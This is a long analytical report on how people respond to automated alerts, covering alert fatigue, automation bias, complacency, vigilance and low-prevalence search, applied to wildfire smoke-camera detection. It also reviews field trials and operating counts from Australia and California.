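Checking took time, and among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, those who could check placed about 19% fewer orders than those who could not. Students who could check were also more careful than the bonus scheme called for. The scheme penalised a needless rework and a missed fault equally, yet they checked alarms that were 90% false far more often than alarms that were 90% true. The researchers suggest that people find it worse to be wrong after ignoring an alarm than after obeying one.

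Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding another task had a larger effect. Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time then ignored most of them, although those whose alarms were true 30% of the time still checked more often than not. Distrust and overload evidently combine to make people ignore alarms, since students kept checking unreliable alarms until they became busier.

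Like the students, a person reviewing smoke alerts can open an image to check each one but has other work waiting. The students' heat image always gave the right answer, but a camera image of haze or lime dust may leave the reviewer unsure even after several minutes, which makes checking less worthwhile.

### False alarms compared with misses

Building on results from his earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance (acting when an alert sounds) from reliance (taking silence to mean that no action is needed). The distinction suggests that false alarms should reduce compliance, because they make an alert less informative, while misses should reduce reliance, because they make silence less informative. If the two were fully separate, Sonoma's dispatchers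 could become slow to answer a detector with many false alarms and still safely ignore the camera wall when the detector was silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students in four groups. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid, which spoke whenever the gauge left its safe range. The other two groups had aids that were right on 48 of 80 trials (60%). One aid's 32 errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses.

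When the gauge had left its range and the aid gave a spoken alert, students with the perfect aid or the one that missed failures responded in about 0.4 seconds. Those with the false-alarm aid took 1.7 seconds, longer than the 0.9 seconds that students with no aid took to notice a failure. The false-alarm group still responded to 93% of true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge.

False alarms seemed to reduce reliance as well. Students with the false-alarm aid tracked the target worse even before an alert sounded, although that aid's silence was always correct. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm overall than misses, perhaps because people notice them more easily and come to see the whole system as faulty.

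Students with the false-alarm aid may have looked at the gauge early because they expected an alert, even if they fully trusted the aid's silence. The aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that the early looks had not made decisions any faster. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms harmed reliance. Their students' trust in the green light depended on how often it was right. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reduce reliance.

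False alarms don't always hurt a person's other work. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a task similar to controlling an aircraft while an alert warned of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the flying task, whereas Dixon's students kept checking and did worse at their other task. A dispatch manager who saw only that calls were being answered promptly might not realise that the dispatchers had stopped looking at the smoke alerts.

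### Is there a minimum reliability?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 that an aid needs to be right about 70% of the time to be better than no aid. According to *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped, hurt or made no difference, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

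Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of a simple score. They got 65%, but with a much wider interval, from 39% to 72%. They could not have estimated a crossing point without two studies by the same research group, which supplied every result in which people did worse with the aid. One of the two was the published version of the Dixon experiment.

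The harm appeared only when people had other work. In every comparison where the aided task was their only one, people did better with the aid. This included a visual search study by St. John and Manes in which only 23% of the aid's alerts were true. This suggests that an analyst who only checks detections could benefit from alerts that would hinder a dispatcher with other work to do.

The 70% figure also refers to reliability rather than positive predictive value. Reliability here is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions not to alert, so it depends on which of those decisions are counted. Rein and colleagues calculated that one version of an air traffic conflict detector was 96% reliable if they counted the times it correctly gave no alert, and 19% reliable if they did not. The same problem arises with smoke cameras, since nearly all of their images show no fire.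 Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between positive predictive value and how much an aid helped, so their analysis doesn't give a fire service a minimum share of true alerts to aim for.

### Air traffic controllers and real alerts

The best evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect comes from professionals at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers at five American facilities that two aircraft might come too close together. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss true alerts or respond late to them more often, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often.

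Wickens and colleagues noticed that controllers often acted before the alert came on. The controllers were already watching the aircraft involved, so they could judge the danger from the radar display. An FAA human factors study of air traffic alerts found that most alerts got no response, and that controllers who did act had usually started before the alert. A controller who doesn't respond to an alert therefore hasn't necessarily ignored a danger.

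If access to other evidence protects people from the cry-wolf effect, removing that access should bring the effect back. The chemical plant experiments fit this prediction. Students who couldn't check other evidence ignored many unreliable alarms, while those who could seldom did. The comparison is imperfect because it is between separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups within one. The controllers' training and their duty to keep aircraft apart may also have protected them from the effect, and the radar data can't separate these influences.

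The study may also have missed the conditions in which distrust becomes severe. It compared false-alert rates at only five facilities, and their 47% average is low compared with smoke detection. Rates in air traffic systems can be much higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months as false. That is only about one alert a day, so a controller there could have good reason to distrust the alerts without being overloaded by them.

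A duty officer usually has less information than a controller. The officer can open the image after an alert arrives, but probably wasn't watching that hillside beforehand. The controllers' results apply better to a tower lookout who can already see the smoke when the detector flags it.

### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

Whether a person should answer an alarm depends on what else they could do with the time. In the invented district, with no first reviewer, about 112 alerts arrive for each real fire the detector finds. At two minutes each, checking them takes a little under four hours per fire. A service could easily decide that this is a good use of a dedicated analyst's time, but a dispatcher on the phone with someone reporting a cardiac arrest should leave the smoke alert alone at least until the call ends.

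The students who ignored unreliable alarms they couldn't check were also behaving sensibly. Right and wrong decisions were worth equal and opposite points, so ignoring alarms that were usually false earned more points than answering them, and left more time for the arithmetic. A fire service would weigh the two errors differently, because a missed fire can do far more harm than an unnecessary check. An officer who ignores weak alerts may use their own time well but leave the service with more risk than it wants.

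Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend giving operators less choice when nobody can verify an alarm. If misses do much more harm than false alarms, they say, operators should have binding orders to respond to every alarm, as pilots do with collision-avoidance warnings. If more than half of the alarms are true, they see no real need to involve a person, since people would respond to nearly all of them anyway. Neither recommendation covers alerts that come with a useful image. For those, their results support easy checks and a moderate workload, which is harder to arrange in a small dispatch room than in a laboratory.

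### From students to duty officers

Short experiments make it easier to isolate causes. Manzey and colleagues could change the share of true alarms while keeping the alarm's error rates the same, which no fire service could do during a real season. They also showed that people can settle into ignoring alarms in less than half an hour. An officer might well do the same within the first few shifts, long before tiredness builds up.

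Half an hour is too short to show how months of broken sleep affect an officer, or whether distrust fades over the winter. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students had about four true ones every 13 minutes, while an officer in the invented district would wait five or six days for one. The students also knew how reliable the alarm was, whereas an officer who dismisses an alert may never find out whether there was a fire.

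These differences could affect responses in opposite directions. An officer has more to lose than a student who forfeits two points, and so may check more carefully. But months of false alarms could wear down habits that last through a short session. Rein and colleagues suggest that experts may also gain less from an imperfect aid than novices do, because experts already do well without one. A firefighter who knows the district's usual smoke might find a mediocre detector more distracting than a student would.

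A service could use its own records to investigate why officers respond slowly to alerts. If officers answer the first alert after several days off as slowly as the last one before their break, tiredness is probably not the main cause. If they are slow only when other incidents are open, overload is more likely. To make these comparisons, the service would need to know when the system sent each alert and when an officer opened it.

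## Experiments on how people check machines that are usually right

When a fire service replaces a poor detector with a very good one, its staff have less reason to ignore alerts, but also less reason to check them. A reviewer shows automation bias if they glance at a grey shape in a box marked "smoke" and pass the alert on, when a longer look would have shown that the shape was a cloud. A tower lookout shows automation complacency if they have learned that the software finds nearly every fire and stop scanning the hills when there is no alert, so they miss the plumes that the software misses.

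Alert fatigue develops after many needless alerts, whereas the reviewer and the lookout trust their software because it has usually been right. The terms for their mistakes, automation bias and complacency, overlap because missing a problem when the machine gives no alert can count as either. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate them by whether the machine's advice is wrong, which triggers automation bias, or missing, which reveals complacency.

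### Failures in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation. In 30-minute sessions, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed high or stayed low throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

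People caught about a third of the malfunctions that the automated routine missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes, so complacency can develop well within a shift. When people had only to watch for malfunctions, they caught them very well regardless of the routine's reliability.

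That result suggests that a vendor's analyst, who only checks detections, would check them better than a dispatcher who also has calls to answer. But it may not hold for every kind of checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that researchers have also found the bias in people with a single task, perhaps because the machine's output was hard to verify. The same could be true of an analyst checking smoke detections, since a faint wisp on a hazy ridge is also hard to verify.

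In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both kinds of mistake. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The aid was usually but not always right. The researchers told everyone that the ordinary instruments were 100% reliable.

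Students with the aid made errors of omission, failing to respond to about 41% of the events it didn't flag. Students who had only the instruments missed about 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its recommendation about 65% of the time when the instruments contradicted it, even though they knew the instruments were completely accurate. A person reviewing a smoke alert has only an image, which may be unclear, and so has weaker evidence for checking the software's advice.

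### Training, expertise and a second person

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who later led the chemical plant experiments, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias also affected experts, and teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. They explained both problems largely by attention. People attend less to whatever the machine is handling, and they sometimes look straight at contradictory evidence without taking it in.

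Later experiments suggest that their conclusion about instructions was too broad. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, asked people to search mammograms with help from software that was sometimes wrong. A mild statement about the software's drawbacks had no effect, but a stronger warning reduced over-reliance, even when cancers were rarer.

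Telling people how accurate the software was, though meant to help, made them rely on it too much, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*. Removing the box from the image doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance either. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, put a written message beside the mammogram instead, and people still relied on the software too much.

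### Watching for a long time

People are also poor at watching for rare events even when they have no software to rely on. During the Second World War, British aircrews searching for submarines missed more radar signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved one step every second but occasionally jumped two, and participants had to report the jumps. The pointer made 12 jumps in 20 minutes, or one in every 100 movements.

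*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on military crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later studies, at least half of the total loss came within the first 15 minutes. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that a 30-minute break restored performance completely. People who were also waiting for a telephone message improved sharply when they received it and were urged to try harder, but they did worse overall, which is discouraging for dispatchers.

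Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of experiments, considers three possibilities: watchers become less able to tell a signal from the background, they become more reluctant to report one, or they stop paying attention for a while. A sharper camera might help with the first problem but would not help with the third.

Smoke is in one respect easier to spot than the jumps of Mackworth's pointer, because a jump is over in a second and a plume may stay in view for an hour. But smoke would appear much less often. Mackworth's participants had 36 signals an hour, while a lookout in the invented district would have one every five days. An audible alert relieves people of most of this watching, as Sonoma County intended, but they would still have to watch for fires that the detector misses.

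### Looking for something rare

Reviewers who open alerts one at a time face a different problem, which is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms.

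About 0.9% of the invented district's alerts are real, which is close to the lower of the two target rates Wolfe tested. The district's reviewer dismisses 10% of real alerts and so misses about 7 fires a year. A reviewer who dismissed 30% would miss about 20.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. When Karla Evans and colleagues slipped known cancers into ordinary clinical work, expert mammographers missed 30% of them, but they missed only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. People can miss extremely rare targets even more often. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%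 of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they said yes. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects. In effect, the reviewer raises a personal threshold on top of the one in the software. Some of this is reasonable, because the best threshold also rises as fires become rarer, but it stops being reasonable if the reviewer forgets how much harm a missed fire can do.

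The shift may be smaller at work than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people in these experiments mostly learn that they were right to say no. A reviewer who dismisses a smoke alert seldom finds out whether that was correct. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may partly reflect selective publication.

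Another explanation for misses, besides a higher personal threshold, is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of the displays and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. When a reviewer's mind has wandered, a break is more useful than advice about thresholds.

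*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled images for training AI and researchers varied how many of the images contained a target. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of images contained one, and reported a target in more than half of the empty images when 90% contained one.

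Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced both errors, but it didn't help in those two extreme conditions, because a majority vote reduces errors only when each person is wrong less than half the time. If three people each have a 30% chance of missing a target, a majority will miss it about 22% of the time. If each has a 55% chance, the majority will miss it about 57% of the time. A fire service could instead act whenever any one reviewer said yes, but this would produce more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together did not help in an experiment by Wolfe's group.

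### Complacency or good sense?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it is a label people apply after a failure. An investigator calls an operator complacent for missing something, then uses the complacency to explain the miss. If nothing had gone wrong, the investigator might have praised the same behavior as a sensible division of effort.

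The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone monitoring several things should check each one according to how likely it is to fail and how serious a failure would be, which means checking a reliable source less often. Even someone who follows the best strategy will therefore sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable source fails. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy required.

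His argument applies quite well to the lookout. In the invented district, the detector misses one fire in ten, or about one every 50 days. Somebody who scanned the hills for ten minutes in every hour, day and night, and saw every visible fire would spend 200 hours scanning for each fire they found that the software had missed. Without the software, they would spend 20 hours per fire. A lookout with other work could reasonably decide to scan less.

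Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that a miss alone doesn't show that someone checked too little, and they pointed to experiments that measured checking directly. Researchers can track eye movements or count how often people open the raw data, then compare the result with what proper verification would take. Controlled experiments also have a comparison group, which an accident inquiry lacks. Skitka's two groups faced the same events with the same instruments, so bad luck can't easily explain why one missed 41% and the other 3%. But Parasuraman's participants had other work, and some of their lost watchfulness may have been reasonable if it let them do that work better.

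Moray's argument also does not settle whose interests the checking serves. A service that keeps a lookout to catch what the software misses would want more scanning than the lookout would choose to do, because the lookout has other duties and sees no fire for weeks.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how much a measure of over-reliance depends on who decides the right answer. People in the experiment classified medical images with and without AI. Judged by the original labels on all 50 images, they accepted a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of AI-assisted trials. The figure was 7.8% when the researchers used an independent radiologist standard and kept only the 27 unambiguous images. In all of the remaining errors, the AI had missed something and people accepted its answer that nothing was wrong. The AI made no false alarms on the unambiguous images, so people had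 none to accept.

How the researchers classified the borderline images had an even bigger effect on the kind of error they found. About 70% of the over-reliance came from accepting false alarms when they counted these images as healthy, but all of it came from accepting misses when they counted them as diseased. A fire service that never sends anyone to check doubtful haze would have the same trouble telling which kind of error its reviewers make.

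### Doctors with an AI adviser

Much of the recent evidence on people who review AI output comes from medical imaging. Doctors reading scans, like people reviewing smoke alerts, look for a faint shape in a picture, but the doctors have much more training and usually more time.

Wrong advice can make skilled readers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment measured what people do when a system they trust suddenly starts making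 many mistakes, and a deployed detector might never fail that often.

Other results are much milder. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays and then saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. If those effects stayed the same at every level of reliability, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. These break-even points treat all errors as equally harmful, but in medicine and firefighting some errors do more harm than others.

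In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases with help from the AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. If people reviewing smoke alerts could confirm one with a large button but had to fill in a form to dismiss it, this would presumably encourage automation bias, while the reverse arrangement would make missed fires more likely.

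Experiments with little at stake may make automation bias look worse than it is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without, all four of which used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Other studies of experts doing such tasks did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker than that from studies of online workers, who are often in a hurry and had no stake in the answer.

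Test sets also tend to contain far more machine errors than real work does. *Automation bias in action* describes a trial with ten British breast-screening readers in which the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false finding by the AI. Researchers need enough errors to measure, but readers who see so many may become more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work.

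Under-trust also appears in real work. *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases* (Iversen, 2025) reports on a screening trial of about 55,000 women in Stockholm. Radiologists were less likely to call women with cancer back for more tests when the AI had flagged the mammogram but no radiologist had. A duty officer is in a similar position when a detector reports smoke that no caller has mentioned and that the officer can barely see. Since early warning is the main reason for buying smoke cameras, this kind of distrust would lead a fire service to dismiss some of the detector's most valuable alerts.

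Moray's argument about sensible looking also applies to radiologists. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support found cancer more accurately, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The researchers called this a more efficient search, but the same eye movements might have looked like complacency if the AI had missed a tumour in an unmarked area.

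### Better alerts and less checking

Fewer false alarms should reduce alert fatigue in fire services, but staff who trust the alerts may stop checking them. The chemical plant experiments support both points, since students ignored reliable alarms less often but also checked them less.

The other evidence is less direct. Parasuraman and colleagues' main finding was about steady versus changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people watch a more reliable machine less closely. Christopher Wickens wrote in slides for NASA that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, but the degree of automation means how much of the job the machine does, not how often it is right. None of these experiments varied the reliability of a smoke detector and counted how often reviewers mistook clouds for smoke or lookouts missed fires.

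Even if the conflict is real, better alerts may still be a net benefit. Suppose the invented district gets a detector that still finds 66 fires a year but raises only 7 false alerts instead of 7,300, so about 90% of its alerts are real. If the reviewer grows careless and approves every alert, officers will receive 7 false alerts a year, compared with 365 under the old detector and a careful reviewer.

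Complacency when the detector is silent could do more harm. The new detector misses about 7 visible fires a year, as the old one did, and a lookout who has stopped scanning won't find them. Fewer false alarms might make the lookout scan less, but the experiments on compliance and reliance disagree about whether false alarms affect how much people trust a detector when it is silent. A detector that missed fewer fires would give the lookout a better reason to stop scanning and leave fewer fires for the lookout to find.

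## Field trials and operating records of smoke cameras

A fire service that uses smoke cameras needs to know how often its reviewers dismiss a real fire. Researchers in Australia made a rough estimate in 2010, although their main aim was to compare cameras with a human lookout.

After the Black Saturday bushfires of February 2009, the Australian Attorney-General's Department wanted figures on the camera systems that companies were offering. Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues tested three of them for the Bushfire Cooperative Research Centre and reported the results in *Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (2010). Two of the systems, FireWatch and Forest Watch, used software to search images for smoke. Operators working for the companies checked the software's alerts and told the fire agency about the ones they thought were real. The third system, EYEfi, didn't yet have automatic smoke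 detection.

### Twelve small fires near Tumut

Each company put a camera on the Mount Tumorrama fire tower near Tumut, in New South Wales, where an experienced lookout was on duty during the day. Over two weeks in March, the researchers lit 12 small fires without telling the lookout or the operators where or when. Fire crews stayed off the radio beforehand. The lookout reported sightings by telephone so operators in the fire control room couldn't overhear them.

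Six of the fires were in forest, between 12 and 21 kilometres from the tower. Each began as a patch of flame about half a metre across. Five spread slowly and one went out by itself. The lookout saw all six, between 9 and 25 minutes after ignition. FireWatch reported one, 35 minutes later than the lookout, when the fire was five times larger. Forest Watch reported none, although poles on the tower partly blocked its view of one site. The researchers let one fire burn through a hectare over about a day, and neither company reported it.

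The other six fires were in heaps of logging debris and patches of dead blackberry. FireWatch, Forest Watch and the lookout each reported three of them. Two burned at night, when the tower was empty. Both companies reported these the same evening, and the lookout found them the next morning.

The researchers also had records of 47 private stubble burns by farmers during the lookout's hours on duty. The lookout reported 45, FireWatch 5 and Forest Watch 2, though many of the burns were well beyond the cameras' intended range of about 15 kilometres. The lookout chose to ignore the other two in order to watch a planned burn elsewhere that had got out of control, which is the kind of sensible neglect Moray had in mind.

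The lookout may have been unusually attentive, since a researcher sat in the tower on three of the days to check the sightings. The weather also matters, because the autumn was mild and damp, and the fires grew slowly and gave off thin white smoke. A summer fire would usually produce more smoke, but hot, windy days also raise dust that hides it. Matthews and colleagues concluded that cameras could not replace staffed towers, but could help at night and in remote places. The software they tested is now 16 years old, so its detection rates are a poor guide to current systems, though their findings about the operators are probably more relevant today.

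### Real fires that operators dismissed

The researchers reported that operators had recognised every false alarm and passed none on. This is slightly generous, because two of the reports counted as detections were apparently triggered by the headlights of vehicles at the site. FireWatch reported one of the night fires 15 minutes before it was lit, and Forest Watch reported the other 10 minutes early. The results count both reports as detections because a fire soon followed in the same place.

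A more serious problem was that FireWatch's operators had rejected correct alerts. After the trial, the researchers gave the companies the time and place of each known burn, and FireWatch searched its records for alerts that its operators had dismissed. Of the 16 burns the operators had failed to report, ten had set off a correct alert that an operator rejected. For three others, the alert came from other smoke nearby, and for one it was a false alarm close to the burn. FireWatch found no alert for the remaining two.

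Two of the ten rejected alerts were for forest fires near Tumut. FireWatch's software had therefore flagged three of the six fires there, but its operators reported only one.

The trial's tables list roughly 30 known burns that FireWatch reported. Its operators dismissed another ten, which suggests that they rejected about a quarter of the real alerts from known burns, compared with a tenth for the reviewer in the invented district. Four of the ten came from a series of debris burns on 17 March, when many plumes rose close together and operators weren't sure how to report them. Matthews and colleagues regarded some of these dismissals as correct. Without those four, the share falls to about one in six.

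FireWatch did this search itself, knowing where the fires had been, and had a commercial reason to blame operators rather than its software. A search of old alerts for a match near a known fire may also find one by chance. But the company sent the researchers a report on each alert, and the researchers accepted the ten as correct.

It isn't clear why the operators rejected them. FireWatch ran seven sensors from two workstations and considered one person able to handle five to eight, so the operators don't seem to have had too many cameras. The published results don't include the number of alerts the software raised, which would show whether the operators were overloaded or had good reason to distrust it. Matthews and colleagues suggested that the cause was inexperience or the difficulty of judging a landscape through a camera. They again called operator skill an important factor in the peer-reviewed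 account, *Field evaluation of two image-based wildland fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2012).

### Phone calls to the Colac control centre

The second part of the 2010 trial used cameras on four fire towers in Victoria's Otway Ranges. When an operator confirmed smoke, the company telephoned the fire control centre in Colac and then sent an email. FireWatch made 217 reports over 70 days and Forest Watch made 101 over 33 days, so each averaged about three a day.

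Staff at Colac found the frequent alerts for safe fires intrusive. The average was three or six calls a day, but some days were much busier. On 20 April the two companies made 31 reports between them, covering 27 different burns. Nearly all the smoke came from farmers and land agencies burning on purpose. The trial's rules caused much of the trouble, because they required companies to report every fire, including those that Colac already knew about.

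Only one wildfire occurred during the trial, near Yeodene. A caller reported it to 000, Australia's emergency number. FireWatch's alert arrived 43 minutes later, after crews had reached the fire.

Comparing the two companies' lists also gives an idea of how many burns they missed. Forest Watch reported 85 burns in the Otways from 6 April onwards, and FireWatch reported only 18 of those. An agency could use this method without lighting any fires, by checking how many caller-reported fires within view of its cameras also appear in the detector's records.

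The trial's researchers had planned to use text messages to measure how quickly reports arrived, but had to abandon the idea because the delays varied too much. They recommended that agencies send the first alert only by methods with a guaranteed delivery time, which ruled out texts and email. That advice is still relevant to the Western Australian trial that Head Topics describes, which sends alerts to officers by text. Mobile networks have improved since 2010, but an ordinary text still has no guaranteed delivery time.

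Radio also let field crews at Tumut hear about a fire at the same time as the control room, because the lookout normally reported smoke on an open channel. The crews could ask the lookout questions and start moving before anyone gave an order. If a message went only to one duty officer, the crews would have to wait for the officer to pass it on.

### Victoria tries again

Victoria has since tested newer software. In its Remote Sensing Bushfire Detection project, Forest Fire Management Victoria, the agency responsible for bushfire risk on public land, set out to assess how reliable and timely commercial smoke detectors are. The federal and state governments each contributed A$1.5 million. During the 2023–24 fire season, the agency had cameras on a trailer and three lookouts, including Peters Hill, which had also been part of the 2010 trial. It planned to add three more sites in 2024–25.

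The trial could show whether modern detectors now match trained observers, because the cameras stand on lookouts where observers also work. Neither government appears to have published results by December 2026, but the state has continued to invest. Mountain Journal's *AI and fire fighting what's going on* (2025) reports that the agency installed another camera at Maldon for the 2025–26 season. When that camera flags smoke, staff either send an aircraft or ask other towers to confirm it. In November 2026 the state agriculture minister announced 11 more cameras on private plantations, in an A$3.8 million project with plantation companies. The announcement, as the Wangaratta Chronicle reported it, mentions the trial but uses a simpler measure as evidence, the number of fires that existing cameras have found.

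### California's missing total

Most current evidence consists of counts like this, usually from the company that sells the detector or the agency that bought it. These counts seldom include false alarms.

In the first two months of Cal Fire's 2023 pilot in California, ALERTCalifornia's software flagged 128 incidents before anyone called 911, and Cal Fire confirmed 77 of them as fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023). That is a positive predictive value of 60% for those early alerts, which is unusually high for such a rare event, possibly because staff removed the obvious false alarms before anything counted as an incident. The other 51 incidents could have been dust, permitted burns or fires that went out before a crew arrived.

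Later figures leave out the unconfirmed alerts. Rogers's *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* reports that the network detected 1,668 fires in 2024, 636 of them (38%) before any 911 call. For 2025, KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) reports a count of 915 early detections from Phillip SeLegue, Cal Fire's staff chief of intelligence, but does not give the total number of detections that year.

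If the cameras detected 1,668 fires again in 2025, their share of early detections rose from 38% to 55%, and the system improved a great deal. If the share stayed at 38%, they detected about 2,400 fires, and early detections may have increased only because California had more fires or more cameras.

The California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force also lists reducing false positives and "watchstander fatigue" among the software's purposes. To judge whether the software has done either, Cal Fire would need to know how many alerts its dispatch centres receive per shift and how many they dismiss.

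### What one company counts as a fire

Pano AI told the Associated Press that its technology detected 725 wildfires in the United States in 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported. The company's chief executive, Sonia Kastner, told KBIA that the software had once mistaken a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for smoke. Pano's analysts presumably exclude such false alarms from the count when they review alerts. The count would also omit any real fire that an analyst wrongly dismissed, unless the company later checked.

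Pano AI counted 1,132 unplanned fires in Australia over the summer of 2025–26, according to Countryman. Of these, 667 were in New South Wales, and Jamie Carter of Forestry Corporation NSW said that 19 cameras had found them. The New South Wales total is almost as high as the company's count for 17 American states in a year.

The contrast within Australia is even sharper:

| Pano AI cameras | Period | Cameras | Unplanned fires | Fires per camera |
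|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Summer 2025–26 | 19 | 667 | 35 |
| Green Triangle, Victoria | 2024–25 season | 7 | 46 | 6.6 |
| Green Triangle, South Australia | 2024–25 season | 8 | 50 | 6.3 |
| Green Triangle, South Australia | 2025–26 season | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |

The South Australian Government (2026) reports that the cameras on its side of the border have found 87 unplanned fires since 2023. They found 25 in the 2023–24 season, 50 in 2024–25 and 12 in 2025–26. During the first season, the Premier of South Australia said the cameras were still being installed. Lightning caused most of the 87 fires, so the count can fall in a season with fewer storms even if the cameras work just as well.

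Weather is a less convincing explanation for the difference between 35 and 1.5 fires per camera. New South Wales may have had far more fires that summer, but its count may also include smaller fires, or the same fire more than once if several cameras detected it. None of these reports defines a detection precisely enough to tell.

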